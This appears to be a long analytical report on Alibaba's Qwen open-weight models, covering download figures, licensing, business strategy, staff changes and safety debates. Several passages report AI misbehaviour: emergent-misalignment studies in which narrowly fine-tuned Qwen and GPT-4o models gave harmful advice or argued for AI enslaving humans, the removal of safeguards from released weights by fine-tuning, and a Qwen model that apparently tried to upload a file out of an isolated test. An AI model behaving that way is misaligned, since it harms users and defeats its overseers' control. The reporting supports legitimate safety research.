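*【2025WAIC】阿里云叶杰平:承诺将核心模型开源开放* (李, 2025), which covers the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, gives the July 2025 figures. Alibaba updated them at its Apsara conference that September. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives the latest figures.

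| Date | Downloads of all Qwen models | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | over 7 million | not given |
| September 2024 | over 40 million | over 50,000 |
| July 2025 | over 400 million | over 140,000 |
| September 2025 | over 600 million | over 170,000 |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 |

The July 2025 announcement came with a claim that Qwen had overtaken Llama as the world's leading open model family. The claim is well supported for derivative models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* also ranks Qwen first by mid-2025.

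The claim about downloads was slightly early at best. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen passed Llama about a month later, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. Meta's own figures would put Llama much further ahead. In December 2024, Meta's *future of ai built with llama* reported 650 million downloads, compared with the 400 million that Alibaba claimed seven months later. But Meta's total included downloads of Llama's derivatives, and Alibaba did not say whether its total did the same.

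The number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition used. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, fewer than Alibaba had claimed in July 2025. Hugging Face's count rose to over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen", so Alibaba was probably using a similarly broad definition and may also have counted models from other sites.

Meta seems to have counted broadly too. It claimed more than 85,000 Llama derivatives in December 2024, but Hugging Face's August 2026 report implies only about 32,000. The September 2024 comparison of 50,000 with 60,000 therefore uses two company totals that Hugging Face's stricter method would probably not reproduce.

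### Three billion downloads, but over what period?

On 14 August 2026, Hugging Face published a report on open models. News outlets combined its figures with a statement from Alibaba, but the outlets disagree about what Qwen's 3 billion downloads cover. In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Rai (2026) wrote that Qwen had accumulated them "in the past six months". China Daily described them as a cumulative total across all platforms. In *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, Zhang (2026) attributed the six-month figure to Hugging Face's report.

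Hugging Face reported a smaller number, about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads from its site in the first seven months of 2026. It counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, so Qwen had about nine times as many downloads as Meta. Rai and Zhang both compare the Google and Meta figures with Alibaba's 3 billion for Qwen, which is not a like-for-like comparison because the 3 billion includes downloads from all platforms.

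The 3 billion figure fits the earlier figures much better if it is cumulative. Alibaba had claimed 600 million downloads by September 2025. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for 2026 gives about 2.65 billion, which leaves some 350 million for the last months of 2025 and for other platforms in 2026. That remainder is plausible, since Lambert and Brand counted 87.5 million downloads on Hugging Face in December 2025 alone. If all 3 billion had come in six months, at least 950 million would have had to come from other platforms, and nobody has published evidence of that.

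It is hard to tell how many people downloaded Qwen models even from the smaller number. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads for all 851,000 models in its study between June 2020 and August 2025. Qwen alone had nearly as many in seven months of 2026. Automated requests probably account for much of the increase, though the two counts may also use different methods.

The August report gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, about half of Alibaba's 300,000. Users added roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of the year, according to the report as quoted by Constellation Research. At that rate the total would reach about 170,000 by the end of October. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) gives a matching figure of "over 170,000" from Hugging Face's autumn review. Alibaba had claimed the same number more than a year earlier.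 The steady growth is good evidence that people were still building on Qwen between major releases, even if many of the new repositories were quantised copies.

### Models and experiments built on Qwen2.5

A few derivatives had far more influence than the rest. The best known are from DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering, and with 671 billion parameters it is too large for most people's hardware. DeepSeek therefore used it to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, a process called distillation. Two were Llama models, and four were Qwen2.5 base models: the 1.5B and 7B mathematics versions and the 14B and 32B general versions.

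DeepSeek's paper on R1 does not explain the choice of Qwen in any detail. Qwen had practical advantages, since Llama 3 had no text models of around 14B or 32B and all four Qwen models had the permissive Apache licence. The distilled 32B model solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems. The same Qwen base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to it directly, so most of the improvement came from R1's examples. By May 2026 the distilled 32B model had 24.7 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand, more than Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

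In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), a group led from Stanford, made a reasoning model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. To make the model reason for longer, they added the word "Wait" at the point where it would have stopped. Together, the fine-tuning and this method raised the score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 56.7%.

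They chose that model because it matched or beat larger open models at mathematics. They suspected that it had already learned to reason from its original training text, and that their 1,000 examples only brought the ability out. If so, the low price depended on far more expensive training that Alibaba had already paid for. The AIME results for both this model and DeepSeek's should also be treated with some caution, because smaller Qwen2.5 models could reproduce some of the 2024 problems from memory.

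Safety researchers used Qwen2.5 to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The models then sometimes gave harmful advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

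Their main experiments used GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Of the open models they tried, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in November 2024, behaved most like GPT-4o, though it gave misaligned answers less often. Because its weights are open, other researchers could also study the problem by examining the model's internals.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the Qwen model trained on insecure code. Qwen2.5's range of sizes let them test whether the effect needs a large model, and they found it even at 0.5B parameters. They also found it in Llama and Google's Gemma models, so it is not unique to Qwen's training.

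## Reception and Alibaba's later choices

Most of the technology press relied on Alibaba's account of the launch. On the day of the keynote, SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba releases 100+ open-source AI models and new text-to-video generator* (2024) repeated the company's counts of models and downloads. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 AI models are gunning for Llama 3's crown* more carefully attributed the benchmark results to Alibaba. It compared the 72B model with the similarly sized Llama 3.1 70B and noted that the 3B and 72B models were not released under the Apache licence.

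Four days after the keynote, DailyAI's *Alibaba’s Qwen 2.5 is top open-source model in math and coding* (2024) stated as fact that the 72B model beat Llama 3.1 405B in math and coding. In the Qwen team's table, Llama scored higher on one test in each subject.

In *More, Better Open Source Options*, The Batch criticised companies that push developers towards paid services by banning commercial use of their free models or capping the revenue that users may earn from them. It applauded Alibaba for keeping most of the Qwen2.5 family open. The praise was fair for most of the models, but the 3B and 72B licences had similar restrictions.

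OpenCompass was the main outside group to run the 72B model in the first weeks, and Alibaba Cloud publicised the result. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on his Mac that November. His first impression was that the excitement about it was "well deserved". Alibaba released that model after the keynote, so his verdict is not evidence about the claims regarding Llama, but it does support Zhou's argument that free models would put useful AI within reach of people who could never train their own. The tests that cast doubt on Qwen2.5's mathematics scores did not appear until 2025.

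### Do free weights cost Alibaba income?

Analysts cited in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) said openness had won Qwen many followers but limited what Alibaba could earn directly from its hosted models. They objected that any cloud provider can download an Apache-licensed Qwen model, run it on its own machines and sell access for less than Alibaba charges, without paying Alibaba.

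The usual reply is that Alibaba makes its money from cloud computing. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size*, open weights attract developers, who then bring their work to Alibaba Cloud, which charges for computing power whatever the model costs. This is plausible for a company that wants to run a large model but has no suitable chips. It is less convincing for Qwen's most popular models, which are small enough to run on a laptop, so their users may never need to rent computing power.

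In March 2026, Alibaba also raised some cloud and storage prices by as much as 34%, according to Ding (2026) in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*. Eighteen months earlier, Zhou had defended price cuts as a way to bring in customers. Ding attributed the change partly to weakness in Alibaba's shopping business, which faced fierce competition in China.

By August 2026, Alibaba was using licences to recover some of the income. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported a plan to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. The Batch described the licence for the next big open model in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Anyone may use Qwen3.8-Max, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit it. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants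 built on it, need a separate licence if that business earns more than $50 million a year.

The last condition, a revenue threshold, is aimed at the companies most likely to take business from Alibaba and affects almost no one else. The Batch had criticised other companies in 2024 for using this kind of threshold.

### Can anyone make released weights safe?

The safety objection is that an open release is permanent, because people keep the copies they have downloaded even if Alibaba deletes the model's page on Hugging Face.

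Those people can also train the safeguards away. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but the model usually keeps the knowledge needed to answer them, so fine-tuning on examples of compliance can bring the answers back. Betley and colleagues' experiment on emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a lot, though they were not trying to remove its refusals.

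This matters more when the model is more capable. Qwen2.5-72B could complete only very short software tasks, so it would have helped a skilled attacker little. Qwen3.8-Max is far more capable. It scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of work tasks, one point above Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another open Qwen model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The attempt alone does not show why the model did it. But if the cause is a fault in the weights, every downloaded copy has it, and Alibaba can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

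Supporters of open weights can cite the same incident, because an outside company found the problem by testing the model. Other outside work on Qwen needed the weights. Wu and colleagues used base models to show that Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions, and outsiders can't examine a base model if a company offers only a chat service. Safety researchers have also used Qwen2.5 to study what changes inside a model when it becomes misaligned.

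Open weights also help with privacy. A business can keep its data on its own machines or, as The Batch pointed out, choose a hosting company that does not retain customers' data.

These are good reasons to have released Qwen2.5, whose capacity for harm was small, but they are weaker for models close to the frontier. Researchers can learn a good deal about safety from a small model, so a company does not need to release its most dangerous model to get the research benefit. Outside scrutiny after a release comes too late to prevent misuse of copies already in circulation. DeepSeek seems to have accepted some of this reasoning. According to a TechNode headline of 4 December 2026, it had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model.

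Alibaba has responded in two ways. In September 2025, it released Qwen3Guard, which McGuinness describes in *Qwen Goes to the Max* as a set of open models that check both users' requests and a model's answers for unsafe content. They range in size from 0.6B to 8B parameters, so a small company can afford to run one beside its main model. This protects the public from careless developers, but malicious ones can leave the filter out.

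The second response was to change the training data. For Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, Alibaba said it had kept material on finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing data should be harder to undo than teaching refusals, since an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. But finding a flaw in order to fix it is also much of the work of an attack. Stan reported these measures for Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed, but open models need them more.

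Zhou does not appear to have answered the safety objection in public. He defends openness on grounds of cost, adoption and technical progress in the press accounts of his 2024 speeches and in his 2025 interview, though he may have discussed safety elsewhere.

### What Alibaba opened and what it kept

Qwen-Max was already closed on the day of Zhou's keynote, and Alibaba has released the weights of a Max model only once. Accounts still differ on when Alibaba began withholding the weights of its best models. The Batch dated the practice to January 2025 in one article and to late 2025 in another, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Stan wrote that Qwen4-Max was closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships".

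| Period | Weights released | Hosted only |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5, up to 72B | Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Turbo |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Max |
| January to July 2026 | Qwen3.5 (eight models), Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (text only), Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Max with image and video input |
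| November and December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |

The table covers only the main releases. A suffix such as "A3B" means a mixture-of-experts model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, a one-trillion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5. Alibaba kept its flagship closed, as it had in 2024. According to The Batch's *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower on Artificial Analysis's index than Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much smaller model that Alibaba had already opened.

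Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical leader, resigned on 4 March 2026, two days after Alibaba released four small models in the open Qwen3.5 family. Zhang linked his departure to a reorganisation. Tongyi Lab planned to split the Qwen team, which handled every stage of training, into separate groups for pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work. The split would have reduced Lin's role, and he believed that people working on different stages should cooperate more closely. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, left the same week. The head of Qwen's coding work had gone to Meta in January.

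Some people suspected that Alibaba had begun setting commercial targets for its researchers. Alibaba denied this and said it had never judged the team by measures such as daily users, according to *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*, a China Daily article on the city website eHangzhou. In an email to staff on 5 March, Eddie Wu promised to keep the open-source strategy and increase spending on AI research.

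In April 2026, four weeks after Wu's email, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus, its third closed model in three days. Ding saw the releases as part of a drive to make money from AI, because closed models give Alibaba more control and let it charge users directly. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud (2026) promised to open selected Qwen3.6 models in "developer-friendly sizes".

None of this broke Wu's promise, which did not specify which models Alibaba would open. But one of the three closed releases, a model that could process speech and images as well as text, evidently Qwen3.5-Omni, was a retreat, because Alibaba had released its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, under the Apache licence only six months earlier.

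In August 2026, Alibaba went further towards openness than it had in 2024. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and published the weights within a week, the first time it had done so for a Max model. The Batch called this a strategic shift.

The free version handles only text, while the hosted one also accepts images and video. The free version also lacks the full million-token context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). Its 2.4 trillion parameters would take up about 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each, 33 times as much as those of Qwen2.5-72B. Few organisations could run a model that large, so most developers would benefit only through hosting companies or smaller models trained on its outputs.

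The Batch was disappointed by the missing features but liked Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released alongside it with all its features and an Apache licence. Qwen3.8-27B can run on a consumer's computer and scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, five points above Qwen3.7-Max, the closed flagship that Qwen3.8-Max had just replaced. Later in the month, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the Qwen4 design that uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*).

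Competition probably explains much of the timing. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, took turns leading the open-weight rankings. Moonshot announced its open Kimi K3 model shortly before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July. Qwen3.8-Max ranked second among open models, behind Kimi K3, which fits Harry Shum's remark that the leader stays closed and the runner-up opens up.

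**November and December 2026.** Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept it closed even though it was not clearly ahead of its rivals, a choice that Shum's rule does not explain. By Alibaba's own charts, it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, DeepSWE, but scored 48.5 on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Although the weights were closed, Alibaba charged a quarter less than it had for Qwen3.8-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

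Alibaba promised at the launch that smaller open-weight versions would follow soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. It released Qwen4-35B-A3B 18 days later. The model has an Apache licence, accepts text, images and video, and has a context window of over a million tokens, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported. It therefore has the main features that the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max lacks, and is small enough for many more people to run. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), written by Hugging Face staff, presented it as a model for people's own devices.

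Alibaba has stayed committed to opening its small and medium-sized models for two years, despite a change of team leader and a push for profit. It has never made the same commitment for its flagship, and August 2026 now looks like an exception.

### Zhou after the keynote

Alibaba made Zhou a partner in December 2025, which put him in the small group at the top of the company. When Lin resigned three months later, Wu told staff that Zhou would continue to lead Tongyi Lab.

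On 8 April 2026, Wu set up a group-wide technology committee and replaced Zhou with Li Feifei as the cloud unit's chief technology officer, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026). Zhou became chief AI architect and kept control of Qwen's development as head of a new business unit formed from Tongyi Lab.

He held that position for two months. On 8 June, Alibaba merged the unit with another laboratory to form a division called Token Foundry, which reported directly to Wu. Zhou became the group's chief scientist, responsible for founding an institute for long-term AI research. *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？* (林, 2026), a *Southern Metropolis Daily* report, and 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴：“周靖人辞职”纯属谣言* both confirm the appointment and carry Alibaba's statement of 14 June that reports of his resignation were false.

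Zhou was no longer running the model unit when Alibaba openly released Qwen3.8-Max in August or when it kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. LatePost had called him the main decision-maker on openness in 2025, but these choices are better evidence of Wu's priorities than of Zhou's.

In September 2026, Alibaba put the researcher Liu Dayiheng in charge of Qwen, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu also presented Qwen at that month's Apsara conference. Zhou had announced seven models there a year earlier. This time he was missing from the main programme and the website's list of guests, according to a single commentator, 正见TrueView (2026), in *周靖人走下主舞台*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

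The columnist argued that each new title had brought Zhou more prestige and less power, as Alibaba moved its attention from building the best model to selling the most tokens. The claim about Zhou's titles fits the June reorganisation, which took the model unit away from him. The columnist also allowed that Alibaba may instead have wanted to free Zhou from daily management so that he could do research, or to avoid depending on one person after Lin's departure. Zhou still appeared in public as chief scientist. At a conference in Shanghai on 10 September, he and Han Xinyi, the chief executive of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, discussed AI agents and how they could understand the people they work for.
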